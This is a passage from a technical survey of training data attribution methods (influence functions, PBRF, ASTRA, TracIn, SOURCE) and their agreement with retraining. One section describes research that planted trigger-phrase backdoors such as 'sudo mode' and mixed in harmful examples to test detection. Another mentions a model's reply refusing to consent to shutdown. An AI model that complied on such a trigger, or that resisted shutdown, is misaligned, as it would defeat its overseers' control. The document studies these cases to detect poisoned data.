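
A low correlation between predicted and actual effects can come from a bad estimate or from noise in the retrained models. Basu and colleagues faced this ambiguity with a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. For two test images, they removed each of the 50 most influential training images and trained for two more epochs. The correlation was below 0.15 for both test images.

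They then trained the original model for two more epochs without removing anything. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. A shift like this would not affect the correlation if it were the same in every retraining run. But they also saw large differences between runs, which could easily hide the effect of removing one of 1.2 million images.

If the noise between runs has three times the standard deviation of the true effects, the earlier formula of Vary and colleagues gives even a perfect estimate a correlation of only 0.32 when researchers retrain once per example. Reaching 0.90 would take 39 runs per example. The effect of a single example is also roughly inversely proportional to the size of the dataset, so doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the number of runs needed if the noise stays the same.

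Removing groups of examples helps because groups have larger effects than single examples. If the effects of 10,000 examples add up, the total effect of a random half of them varies about 50 times as much as the effect of a single example. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is computed by removing random subsets.

### Why the estimates fade

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) controlled the noise differently, by comparing pairs of runs that used the same batches in the same order and the same random numbers. The runs in each pair differed only in the weight given to certain examples.

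They first prove that a non-convex loss is less of a problem than it seems. If the Hessian is invertible at a stationary point (where the gradient is zero), slightly changing an example's weight creates a new stationary point nearby, and the influence function predicts its location to first order. However, training on the changed loss may not end there.

To follow what training does, let d_t be the derivative of the weights at step t with respect to the extra weight ε on an example. Written one step at a time, Schioppa and colleagues' result is

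d_{t+1} = (I − η_t H_t) d_t − η_t g_t,

where η_t is the learning rate, H_t is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch, and g_t is the gradient of the reweighted example's loss. The last term is the direct effect of the example at step t. The first term carries earlier differences forward. TracIn, a popular method that adds up gradient products from several checkpoints, omits H_t and so ignores how an early change affects later steps.

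Small enough steps shrink earlier differences in directions where the loss curves upwards, but the differences grow in directions where it curves downwards. The most negative curvature in the researchers' ResNet was about −5. At a learning rate of 0.01, a difference in a direction with this curvature would grow by 5% per step, or about 130-fold over 100 steps if the curvature stayed the same.

They also prove an upper bound on the distance between the two runs,

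‖θ_ε − θ₀‖ ≤ C ε S (1 + e^(2AS)),

where θ_ε and θ₀ here are the final weights with and without the extra weight, and S is the sum of the learning rates so far. C limits how much the extra weight changes the gradient, and A limits how quickly gradients change as the weights move. If the distance really grows exponentially, a first-order expansion in ε soon becomes useless.

To see whether real runs diverge this fast, they continued training from a checkpoint with and without extra weight on 16 examples. They used BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews from SST-2, and a ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. In both models, the distance between the two runs grew exponentially with S, quickly at first and then more slowly. During BERT's slower phase, the logarithm of the distance rose by 30 to 130 per unit of S. At that rate, with BERT's learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the distance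 would double every 530 to 2,300 steps.

A second experiment tested the influence scores themselves:

1. Choose 32 training examples and 16 test examples, and compute their influence scores at a checkpoint.
2. For each training example, continue training with a slightly lower weight on it, subtracting 1/100 of its loss from the batch loss.
3. At every step, compare the test losses with those of an otherwise identical run without this change.
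4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the scores and the loss differences over all 512 pairs.

They repeated this nine times with different examples. For BERT, the correlation was high for a few steps and then quickly fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it peaked at about 0.3 and faded more slowly. SST-2 has about 67,000 training examples, so one epoch at their batch size of 128 takes over 500 steps, and the scores for BERT stopped being useful long before then.

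Neither starting from a later checkpoint nor using three checkpoints for TracIn prevented the fading. BERT's scores faded more slowly with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, but adjusting the gradients for Adam's rescaling made the predictions worse.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effects of training for only a limited number of steps, and that researchers should not judge them by retraining. The experiment supports the first claim for individual pairs of runs. But once two runs have diverged, the difference between them may depend mostly on details specific to those runs, almost as if they had used different seeds. An estimate could correctly predict an example's average effect over many seeds and still be uncorrelated with the difference between a single pair of runs. A developer usually cares about the average, which this experiment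 did not measure.

### Retrieval tests on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, report that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b chat models with LoRA on three kinds of data:

- 20 harmful requests and answers, mixed with harmless instructions
- sentences or problems from several classes, such as emotions, grammatical transformations and types of arithmetic
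- harmful requests with a trigger phrase, such as "sudo mode", that makes the model comply

For each test example, they checked whether the top-ranked training example was of the same kind. They tried two influence methods, DataInf and LiSSA, and a plain gradient product that leaves out the Hessian. The table shows the range of accuracies (%) for these three gradient-based methods, alongside the accuracy of a simple method that compares the model's internal representations.

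| Task | Llama, gradients | Llama, representations | Mistral, gradients | Mistral, representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 | 92.5–95.0 | 97.5 | 82.5–92.5 | 100 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 | 0.1–7.3 | 97.7 | 10.0–21.2 | 96.0 |
| Emotions | 26.7–33.2 | 88.5 | 35.5–43.8 | 92.2 |
| Grammar | 14.0–39.0 | 100 | 32.0–54.1 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 98.0–99.0 | 100 | 94.0–96.0 | 100 |
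| One trigger | 72.0–73.0 | 100 | 79.0–82.0 | 100 |
| Five triggers | 26.0–42.6 | 100 | 16.3–20.0 | 95.7 |

With 20 harmful examples among 250, random guessing would have been right 8% of the time. For Llama, the best gradient-based method was right 7.3% of the time, and the other two were right less than 1% of the time. Comparing representations is the better tool here for finding suspicious training data.

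However, these accuracies measure whether a method retrieves related examples, and removing a related example may not have a large effect. As with the two identical training examples described earlier, removing one of 20 similar harmful requests could have little effect if the other 19 remain.

The harmful examples had a large effect as a group. Llama complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after training on harmless data alone and with 90.48% after training on the mixture. A method that ranks harmless examples first for almost every harmful answer therefore misses something important. But the researchers did not test whether the harmful group's total score predicts the increase in compliance.

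They came closer to a retraining test when they fine-tuned new models only on the examples each method ranked highest. For emotions and grammar, the examples chosen by gradient-based methods produced less accurate models than those chosen using representations. For arithmetic, every method's examples produced models that did about as well as those trained on the full dataset. This tests whether the chosen examples are useful on their own, not whether a method can predict the effect of removing them from the full dataset.

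Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failures, one of which is that the Hessian adds little to a plain gradient product. They argue that the damped inverse Hessian, (H + λI)⁻¹, is close to I/λ when H has a low rank. They put the error of this approximation at about ‖H‖/λ², but a low rank does not make this number small. With damping of 0.1, the true inverse multiplies a direction with curvature 10 by about 0.1, while the approximation multiplies it by 10. Their better evidence is that LiSSA and the plain product gave almost identical results, but this could also mean that LiSSA stopped before converging.

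Their second explanation is that fine-tuned models may not have converged. In their tests, the gradient-based rankings changed unpredictably during training, while the rankings from representations stayed accurate. Poor convergence may well contribute to the failures, but it can't fully explain them, because Koh and Liang's small network had not converged either.

The third explanation is that changes in the weights do not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama's weights equally far, by about 0.13, but only the harmful data made it comply. This is a good argument against measuring influence by the distance moved. It is only weak evidence against influence functions, which also account for direction by multiplying the movement by the probe's gradient.

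### Better solvers

Some of the poor results come from computing the inverse Hessian inaccurately. Schioppa and colleagues found that the usual conjugate gradient method gave correlations around zero throughout, because it assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction. They got the useful early scores only after switching to a solver without this assumption.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, introduced a more accurate solver called ASTRA. It looks for the vector v = (G + λI)⁻¹∇m, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix and m is the probe. Researchers had two main ways of finding v:

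- EKFAC treats the layers as independent, which makes G easy to invert. But more compute does not remove the error this causes.
- LiSSA starts from a rough guess and corrects it repeatedly, often thousands of times. Stopping after J corrections of size α acts like extra damping of about 1/(αJ).

ASTRA starts from EKFAC's answer and repeatedly corrects it:

v ← v − α (P + λI)⁻¹ [(G + λI)v − ∇m],

where P is EKFAC's approximation of G. The expression in square brackets is the error that remains. Multiplying it by (P + λI)⁻¹ enlarges the corrections in directions with little curvature, where LiSSA is slowest. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 to 300 corrections. Directions with little curvature turned out to be important, because leaving them out made the predictions clearly worse on two image datasets.

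In tests on image classifiers, regression models and GPT-2 fine-tuned for three epochs on WikiText-2, influence functions computed with ASTRA had an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings. Averaging the estimates from models trained with different seeds often raised this to 0.6. The improvement over EKFAC was largest for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the averaged ASTRA estimates scored 0.6 and EKFAC scored 0.25.

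These results show that influence functions can roughly predict the effects of retraining over several epochs. They may still be consistent with the fading that Schioppa and colleagues observed, because each LDS subset leaves out half the data, whereas Schioppa and colleagues slightly changed the weight of one example. Wang and colleagues also averaged the results of many runs for each subset, 10 for GPT-2 and 50 for ResNet-9, which largely cancelled out differences between individual runs.

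Noise in the retrained models explains little of the gap between 0.6 and a perfect score. Given Vary and colleagues' noise estimates for similar tasks, a perfect forecast would score about 0.98 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for CIFAR-10. The rest of the gap must come mainly from the influence estimates.

Some of that error also comes from random seeds, because an estimate from one trained model partly reflects that model's particular weights. Averaging over several models reduces this error but cannot remove errors that all the models share. On the FashionMNIST dataset, averaging greatly improved the scores, and Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness in training was the main obstacle there.

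### What a better solver cannot fix

Even an exact solver gives only the first-order effect of a small change in an example's weight, which can be an inaccurate prediction of what retraining does. For networks that Basu and colleagues trained on the Iris dataset without weight decay, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.51 even with the exact Hessian. Bae and colleagues split the mismatch with retraining into five parts, only one of which is solver error.

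Even with a better solver, the estimated effect of a group is also still the sum of its members' estimated effects. This sum can be far too small when the examples can replace one another. Two identical examples can do this, and similar harmful examples might.

Another limitation is that, when the probe is the loss on another example, the influence function predicts that reweighting A affects B exactly as much as reweighting B affects A. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (Matelsky, Ungar and Kording, 2024) fine-tuned the language model Phi-3 on one short text at a time, measured the change in its loss on others, and found that the effects were generally asymmetric. The experiment did not directly test removing an example from a larger dataset, and an optimizer such as Adam can cause asymmetry even in a single step. But the influence function formula is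 symmetric however accurately the Hessian is inverted.

Methods that differentiate through the whole training run, such as MAGIC, do not require the model to have reached a minimum. They still need a completed run, as ordinary influence functions do, so a developer can use either to investigate a fine-tuned model but not to decide whether to fine-tune it.

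## What does keeping the model close to its starting point recover?

When influence estimates fail to match retraining, the calculation may be wrong, or it may correctly answer a different question. To find out which, Bae and colleagues went from retraining to the influence formula in five steps and measured how much the model's outputs changed at each one:

1. Continue training from the trained weights instead of starting again from random ones (the warm-start gap).
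2. Add a penalty on moving away from the trained weights, which is equivalent to damping (the proximity gap).
3. Replace the loss on the training data with a penalty on changing the model's predictions (the non-convergence gap). The solution is now the PBRF.
4. Linearize this problem (the linearization error).
5. Solve it approximately with LiSSA (the solver error).

The paper calls the first three differences gaps because each of those steps changes the quantity being estimated. Only the linearization and solver errors are inaccuracies in the estimate itself.

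### The size of each part

For each model, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the average distance between the model's outputs on the training data before and after each step. The rows can't be compared with each other because the models have different numbers and kinds of outputs.

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
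|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
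| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The three gaps make up about 95% of the summed distances for the Transformer, a small language model trained for ten epochs, and over 99% for the other neural networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions fail to match retraining mostly because they estimate a different quantity.

The small linearization errors are weaker evidence than they look, because removing one example from thousands, under two penalties, hardly moves the model. The PBRF and its linearized version therefore both stay near the trained weights, so their outputs cannot differ much. The Transformer, the model in the table most like those developers fine-tune, also had by far the largest linearization error.

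The warm-start gap may partly reflect noise. Schioppa and colleagues found that nearly identical runs can drift far apart, and this can happen even if removing an example has little effect on average.

In further tests on an MLP, wider networks had smaller linearization errors, longer training narrowed the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five parts. Removing more examples sharply increased the linearization error, which matters for fine-tuning because the developer wants to know the effect of a whole dataset.

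### Deriving the damped formula

Let θˢ be the weights at which training stopped, whether or not it had converged, and let f(θ, xᵢ) be the model's output for training input i. To estimate the effect of removing an example z from n examples, Bae and colleagues choose the weights θ that minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

with ε = 1/n. The PBRF is this solution as a function of ε. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, which undoes some of what the model learned from it. The last term holds the weights in place, and the first holds the predictions in place.

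D is the Bregman divergence of the loss. For a new output y and an old output yˢ, it is the amount by which the loss at y exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from yˢ:

D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ) · (y − yˢ).

For the squared loss ½(y − target)², D simplifies to ½(y − yˢ)². This does not depend on the target, so it measures how far a prediction has moved rather than how well it fits the data. For cross-entropy, D is the KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones.

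When ε = 0, only the two penalties remain in the objective. Neither can be negative and both are zero at θˢ, so θˢ minimizes the objective, as the influence formula requires, even if training stopped early.

To linearize the objective, write Δθ = θ − θˢ and make three replacements. The outputs become f(θˢ, xᵢ) + JᵢΔθ, where Jᵢ contains the first derivatives of output i. The divergence becomes its quadratic approximation, and the loss on z becomes its slope. Apart from a constant, this leaves

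½ Δθᵀ G Δθ − ε ∇L(z; θˢ) · Δθ + (λ/2)‖Δθ‖²,

where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δθ = ε (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z; θˢ),

which is the damped influence formula.

The derivation also shows why G can replace the Hessian. The full Hessian includes the second derivatives of the network's outputs, multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. The Bregman divergence has zero gradient at the old outputs, so those terms vanish and G is the exact Hessian of the first term at θˢ.

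### How damping shrinks the forecast

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which is also its output for every input. It trains on ten examples under the loss ½(θ − target)². Nine have a target of 1 and the tenth has a target of 11. Training to convergence takes θ to the average target, 2. Retraining without the tenth example takes θ to 1, so the true effect of removing that example is −1.

At θ = 2, the outlier's gradient is 2 − 11 = −9 and G is 1. The influence formula therefore predicts a change of −0.9/(1 + λ). Solving the PBRF's objective exactly gives −0.9/(0.9 + λ).

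| Damping λ | Retraining | PBRF | Influence formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| 0.1 | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.82 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −0.47 | −0.45 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

Without damping, the PBRF equals retraining, and the formula is 10% too small because it doesn't account for the curvature lost when the outlier is removed. As damping increases, the formula approaches the PBRF, but both approach zero. At λ = 9, they differ by 1%, and each predicts less than a tenth of the true effect.

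With many weights, damping also changes the relative size of effects. It multiplies the forecast in a direction of curvature c by c/(c + λ). At λ = 0.001, which Bae and colleagues used in most of their experiments, a direction of curvature 1 keeps 99.9% of its effect, while one of curvature 0.0001 keeps 9%. Damping therefore suppresses effects in flat directions, and the tests of ASTRA found that these directions mattered for predicting retraining.

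The one-weight model also illustrates the non-convergence gap. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 and stops early at θ = 1. Continuing without the outlier leaves θ at 1, because the nine remaining targets are all 1, so the outlier appears to have no effect if we compare this run with the stopped model. But continuing with the outlier takes θ to 2. Removing the outlier therefore changes the result of continued training by −1, which matches the undamped influence formula at θ = 1.

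### Agreement with the PBRF and with retraining

Bae and colleagues also compared the predicted effects on test loss with the effects of actually removing the examples. The first three columns of numbers are Pearson correlations with the influence estimates, and the last column shows Spearman correlations.

| Model and data | Retrained from scratch | Training continued | PBRF | PBRF, ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
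| MLP, concrete strength | −0.11 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| MLP, energy use | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| MLP, FashionMNIST | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| LeNet, MNIST | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removed examples per model, most of the correlations with retraining are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The agreement with the PBRF is far too strong to be due to chance, although the rank correlation for LeNet is only moderate.

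A less prominent experiment comes closer to what developers want to know. Bae and colleagues continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference, as in the one-weight model above. Across four MLPs, influence estimates computed with the ordinary Hessian correlated with this difference at 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 when the only continued run was the one without the example. The comparison involves no penalty on weights or predictions, so influence functions can predict something about ordinary continued training, at least in small networks.

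### Influence estimates for a model with 52 billion parameters

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used the PBRF to justify computing influence for much larger models. The PBRF is well defined even though these models have no unique minimum and are not trained to convergence. They used EKFAC to approximate (G + λI)⁻¹ for the MLP layers of four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

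"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checked its estimates against the PBRF, using 500 random training examples for each test output. Retraining would have taken too much compute, and the paper argues that it was the wrong comparison anyway. The tests covered small networks and the 810-million-parameter model, for which the PBRF was approximated with many steps of Adam. EKFAC matched the PBRF about as well as the much slower LiSSA did, and both did better than a plain gradient product.

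They did not run this check on the 52-billion-parameter model, which produced their most striking results. In one test, they looked for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage they found was from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer asks its departing crew why they cannot stay. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. Because the kind of passage that was most influential changed so much with model size, a successful check on the smallest model is limited evidence about the largest.

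The check also used Pearson correlation, which does not test the size of the estimates, but Grosse and colleagues interpret the sizes as well. An influence of 1 means that adding one copy of a passage would raise the log-probability of the reply by 1, and no passage had that much influence on any of the eight replies they plotted. They infer that the model learned these replies from many passages together. This may well be right, but damping also shrinks the estimates. They set the damping to a tenth of each layer's average curvature, which halves the estimated effect in directions where the curvature equals the damping, and shrinks it more in flatter directions.

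The main limitation, which Grosse and colleagues acknowledge, is that they do not test how well the PBRF describes the training phenomena they want to understand. They expect it to miss large changes, such as the formation of complex circuits or a global rearrangement of the model's internal representations. They also studied only pretrained models, although the assistant whose replies they analysed had been fine-tuned.

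Later work has largely adopted the PBRF as the target. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates estimates for groups of examples against it, rather than against the response to the reweighted training loss. Close agreement with the PBRF shows that the approximation is accurate, but not that ordinary training would have the predicted effect. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, interprets its scores more cautiously, as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight rather than as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it.

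### Penalizing the training itself

A developer can also keep the model close to its starting point by changing the training instead of the forecast. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Rahimi Afzal and colleagues add the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the fine-tuning loss. They apply it only where moving back towards the starting weights would not raise the task loss.

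Their theory covers squared loss and very small steps. Let R be the size of the initial error on the training data, α the largest gradient of the outputs, and β the fastest rate at which that gradient changes as the weights move. After training time t,

‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ 2αR (1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

Without a penalty, this bound becomes 2αRt and grows for as long as training continues. With one, it never exceeds 2αR/λ. The distance between the outputs of the real and the linearized model on the training data is then at most

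2α²R (4βR/λ + 1) (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

As λ approaches zero, this second bound becomes 4α²βR²t². With the penalty, the bound therefore grows roughly linearly with training time instead of quadratically, which is an improvement for long runs.

But the second bound doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of a long run. Neither model's error on the training data rises above R, so their outputs on that data are never more than 2R apart. With α = β = R = 1 and t = 10, the bound is 400 without a penalty and about 90 with λ = 1, although the distance can't exceed 2 in either case.

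The problem arises partly because the proof penalizes only the real model, not the linearized one. Suppose a model's output is its single weight θ, which starts at 0 and is trained with the loss (θ − 1)². With λ = 2 applied throughout, the penalized run ends at 0.5 and the unpenalized one at 1. The model is exactly linear, so the whole difference comes from the penalty. A developer making a forecast should apply the same penalty to both models.

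### What the penalty did in practice

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the penalty by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with LoRA and a version of Adam. They used CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, and SST-2, a set of film reviews. The table shows how far the weights moved, the gap between the real and linearized models' outputs, and accuracy (%).

| λ | CoLA, distance | CoLA, gap | CoLA, accuracy | SST-2, distance | SST-2, gap | SST-2, accuracy |
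|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

A penalty of 10 barely reduced accuracy and narrowed the gap between the two models by 24% on CoLA and 17% on SST-2. A penalty of 50 narrowed it further but reduced accuracy by 5.1 points on CoLA and 2.3 on SST-2. On SST-2, weak penalties made the gap wider than no penalty did, even though the weights moved much less. The researchers' summary that a stronger penalty brings the two models closer is therefore only roughly true for CoLA, and it is wrong for weak penalties on SST-2.

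The gap also shrank much less than the distance the weights moved. If the gap came only from the curvature of the outputs, it should shrink roughly with the square of that distance. On CoLA, the strongest penalty cut the distance by 71%, which should have cut the gap by over 90%, but the gap fell by 28%. Something else must account for most of the remaining gap, perhaps a difference in where the two models ended up.

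Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also use the kernel at the starting weights to predict how well fine-tuning will work. They show that the final training loss lies between two limits set by the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues. The smallest is almost always close to zero, so the range is very wide. For one kernel they report, the limits are about 0.1% and 96% of the loss of a model that always outputs zero.

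The kernel's condition number gave better results. It is the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, after adding a small constant to both. Tasks with a lower condition number tended to have a lower loss after fine-tuning. Computing it took 245 seconds for Yelp reviews, compared with almost 13 hours for fine-tuning. But the condition number was little help in choosing which weights to train for a given task. On Yelp, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 across four choices of weights, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%.

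### Is a model that barely moves worth forecasting?

One objection to both corrections is that they make the forecast more accurate by making the change smaller. In the one-weight example, heavy damping brought the formula within 1% of the PBRF, but both missed over 90% of the true effect. Such agreement is little use to a developer whose training run will move the model far from its starting point.

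Bae and colleagues reply that many uses of influence functions do not depend on exact retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a small version of MNIST, then ranked every example by the PBRF's estimate of how much removing it would change its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled examples, and influence functions also did much better than random checking. Someone cleaning a dataset needs this ranking more than an accurate forecast of the retrained model.

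The reply is less convincing for unintended generalization. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) explains that an example scores highly when giving it more weight strengthens the target behaviour while changing the model's other behaviour little. This helps find examples of a particular concept. But emergent misalignment is a broad change, and the PBRF penalizes broad changes on whatever data its first term covers. If those data include ordinary conversations, the forecast assumes that fine-tuning will mostly preserve the model's replies to them, which is what the developer wanted to check.

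The objection is weaker against penalized training, because the developer then uses the model that stayed close to its starting point, so a forecast about that model is the relevant one. A test on probes is still missing, since the bound and the measured gaps concern only outputs on the task.

Neither correction gives a developer a reliable forecast before ordinary multi-epoch fine-tuning. The PBRF justifies using influence functions after training, to look for the examples behind a behaviour that has already appeared. The penalty can help before training, but only if the developer then trains with it, since Rahimi Afzal and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover fine-tuning without an explicit penalty. A moderate penalty reduces accuracy so little that it may be worth trying, as long as the developer first checks on a few short runs that it improves the forecast for the probes that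 matter.

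## What does following the training trajectory recover?

Influence functions usually use only the weights at the end of training. Trajectory-based methods also use weights from earlier in training, so they can account for the optimizer, the number of steps and the order of the data.

### Carrying an effect through later steps

Schioppa and colleagues' recurrence, described earlier, tracks the effect of reweighting an example one step at a time. Unrolling means writing this out over the whole run. Suppose gradient descent uses example z at step s of a run with T steps. Leaving z out of that step changes the final weights by approximately

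η_s (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇L(z; θ_s),

where η_k is the learning rate at step k and H_k is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The gradient on the right, multiplied by η_s, is the direct effect of the omission. Each bracket describes what one later step does to that effect. Taking the inner product with the probe's gradient at the final weights gives the effect on the probe.

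A model with one weight, θ, shows what the brackets do. θ starts at 0, and the model trains for two steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The first step trains on example A, whose loss is ½(θ − 2)², and raises θ to 0.2. The second trains on example B, whose loss is ½c(θ − 1)², where c is the curvature. Without A, the second step starts from 0 instead of 0.2.

| Curvature c | Final θ with A | Final θ without A | Effect of A |
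|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 2.2 | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| −5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The effect of A is always 0.2 × (1 − 0.1c), where c is the curvature. A curvature of 5 halves the effect because B moves both versions of the model towards the same point, and a curvature of 10 reduces it to zero. At 25, the second step overshoots that point, and the effect becomes −0.3, which is reversed and larger than the 0.2 at zero curvature. Negative curvature moves the two versions further apart.

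The trajectory-based methods below differ mainly in how much of this product they keep.

### TracIn: adding up gradient products

TracIn leaves out the brackets. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from simple bookkeeping. If each step uses one training example, the loss on a test example changes a little at each step, and these changes add up to the total change over the run. TracIn credits each change to the example used at that step. To first order, the credit that training example z receives for lowering the loss on test example z′ is

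Σ η_t ∇L(z; θ_t) · ∇L(z′; θ_t),

summed over the steps t that used z. This is the one-step prediction, recomputed as the weights move. The practical version evaluates the products only at saved checkpoints, so it costs one gradient per training example per checkpoint.

The first-order approximation is very accurate over a single training step. For a network with 240,000 weights trained on MNIST, the predicted and actual changes in test loss at each step had a Pearson correlation of 0.978. TracIn is also good at finding mislabelled data. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a plausible wrong label, then ranked all the images by how much each one influenced its own loss. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, while the top 20% of the influence function ranking contained less than half. Both methods used only the network's last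 layer.

Neither test measures the effect of removing an example. In the two-step model with c = 5, TracIn credits A with 0.2 and B with 0.4, which correctly add up to the final weight of 0.6, but removing A lowers that weight by only 0.1. With the two identical training examples from earlier, TracIn credits each with half of the run's effect, although removing either one alone changes nothing. Pruthi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because near copies can matter together even when none matters alone. Sharing credit this way is reasonable for explaining what a run did, but it can mislead a developer deciding which examples to delete.

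*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) accounts exactly for how each training step changes a model's output, including under AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. It averages the output's gradient along the straight line between the weights before and after each step, and adds a term for weight decay. With 100 points on each line, the summed products reproduced every classification made by three small networks. With 10 points, they reproduced only 74.8% of the answers of a small Transformer trained on modular addition. The exact match follows from calculus, so the experiment mainly checks the numerical integration.

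The result clarifies why one-step predictions fail over long runs. First derivatives taken along the training path are enough to account for everything a model learned, however far its features moved, but a forecast made before training can use only the derivatives at the start.

### SOURCE: a few segments with constant statistics

Unrolling a run exactly requires the weights at every step. According to Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest model to which anyone had applied it had about 300,000 weights. Their own method, SOURCE, approximates the brackets from a handful of checkpoints:

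1. Divide the run into segments. Most of their experiments use three segments and six checkpoints.
2. Average the gradients and the EKFAC approximation of the curvature within each segment, and treat these averages as constant there.
3. Calculate the effect that each example builds up during a segment.
4. Calculate how much of that effect survives the later segments, and add up the results.

Consider a segment of K steps with learning rate η, average curvature G and average example gradient g. For a dataset of N examples, removing the example shifts the weights at the end of the segment by

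(1/N) (I − e^(−ηKG)) G⁻¹ g,

and a later segment multiplies that shift by its own e^(−ηKG). The exponential is the same kind of term as in the kernel regression formula.

This formula also gives a reason for damping. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, it multiplies the gradient by 1.0 in a direction of curvature 1, by 6.3 at curvature 0.1 and by 9.5 at curvature 0.01. The ordinary influence formula with damping of 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 here, gives 0.9, 5.0 and 9.1. Influence functions are therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment, and the right amount of damping depends on the length of the run. Shorter runs need more damping because they leave the parameters mostly unchanged in directions of low curvature.

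The survival term measures how much earlier influence remains after fine-tuning. Over a segment like the one above, a shift almost disappears in a direction of curvature 1 but keeps 90% of its size at curvature 0.01. What a model learned in pretraining should therefore survive best in directions that hardly affect its loss on the fine-tuning data.

SOURCE takes about as much compute as one influence function calculation per checkpoint, which in these experiments was six times the compute of a single calculation. Averaging the weights within each segment reduces this to three times.

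Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models with up to 120 million weights. When every method used a single training run, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions. When they averaged scores over ten runs, it led on every task except CIFAR-10. SOURCE helped most on models that had trained for only three epochs on partly corrupted data. Influence functions did worse than TracIn on these models, as one would expect when training is far from a minimum. SOURCE also did well when a model trained on one dataset and then on another, a simple version of pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

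SOURCE uses EKFAC, which approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix. That matrix has no negative curvature, so in SOURCE an effect can shrink or persist but never grow. SOURCE would therefore get the last two rows of the two-step table wrong. Schioppa and colleagues found negative curvature in a real network, so this limitation may matter in practice.

### Data value embedding: keeping track of time

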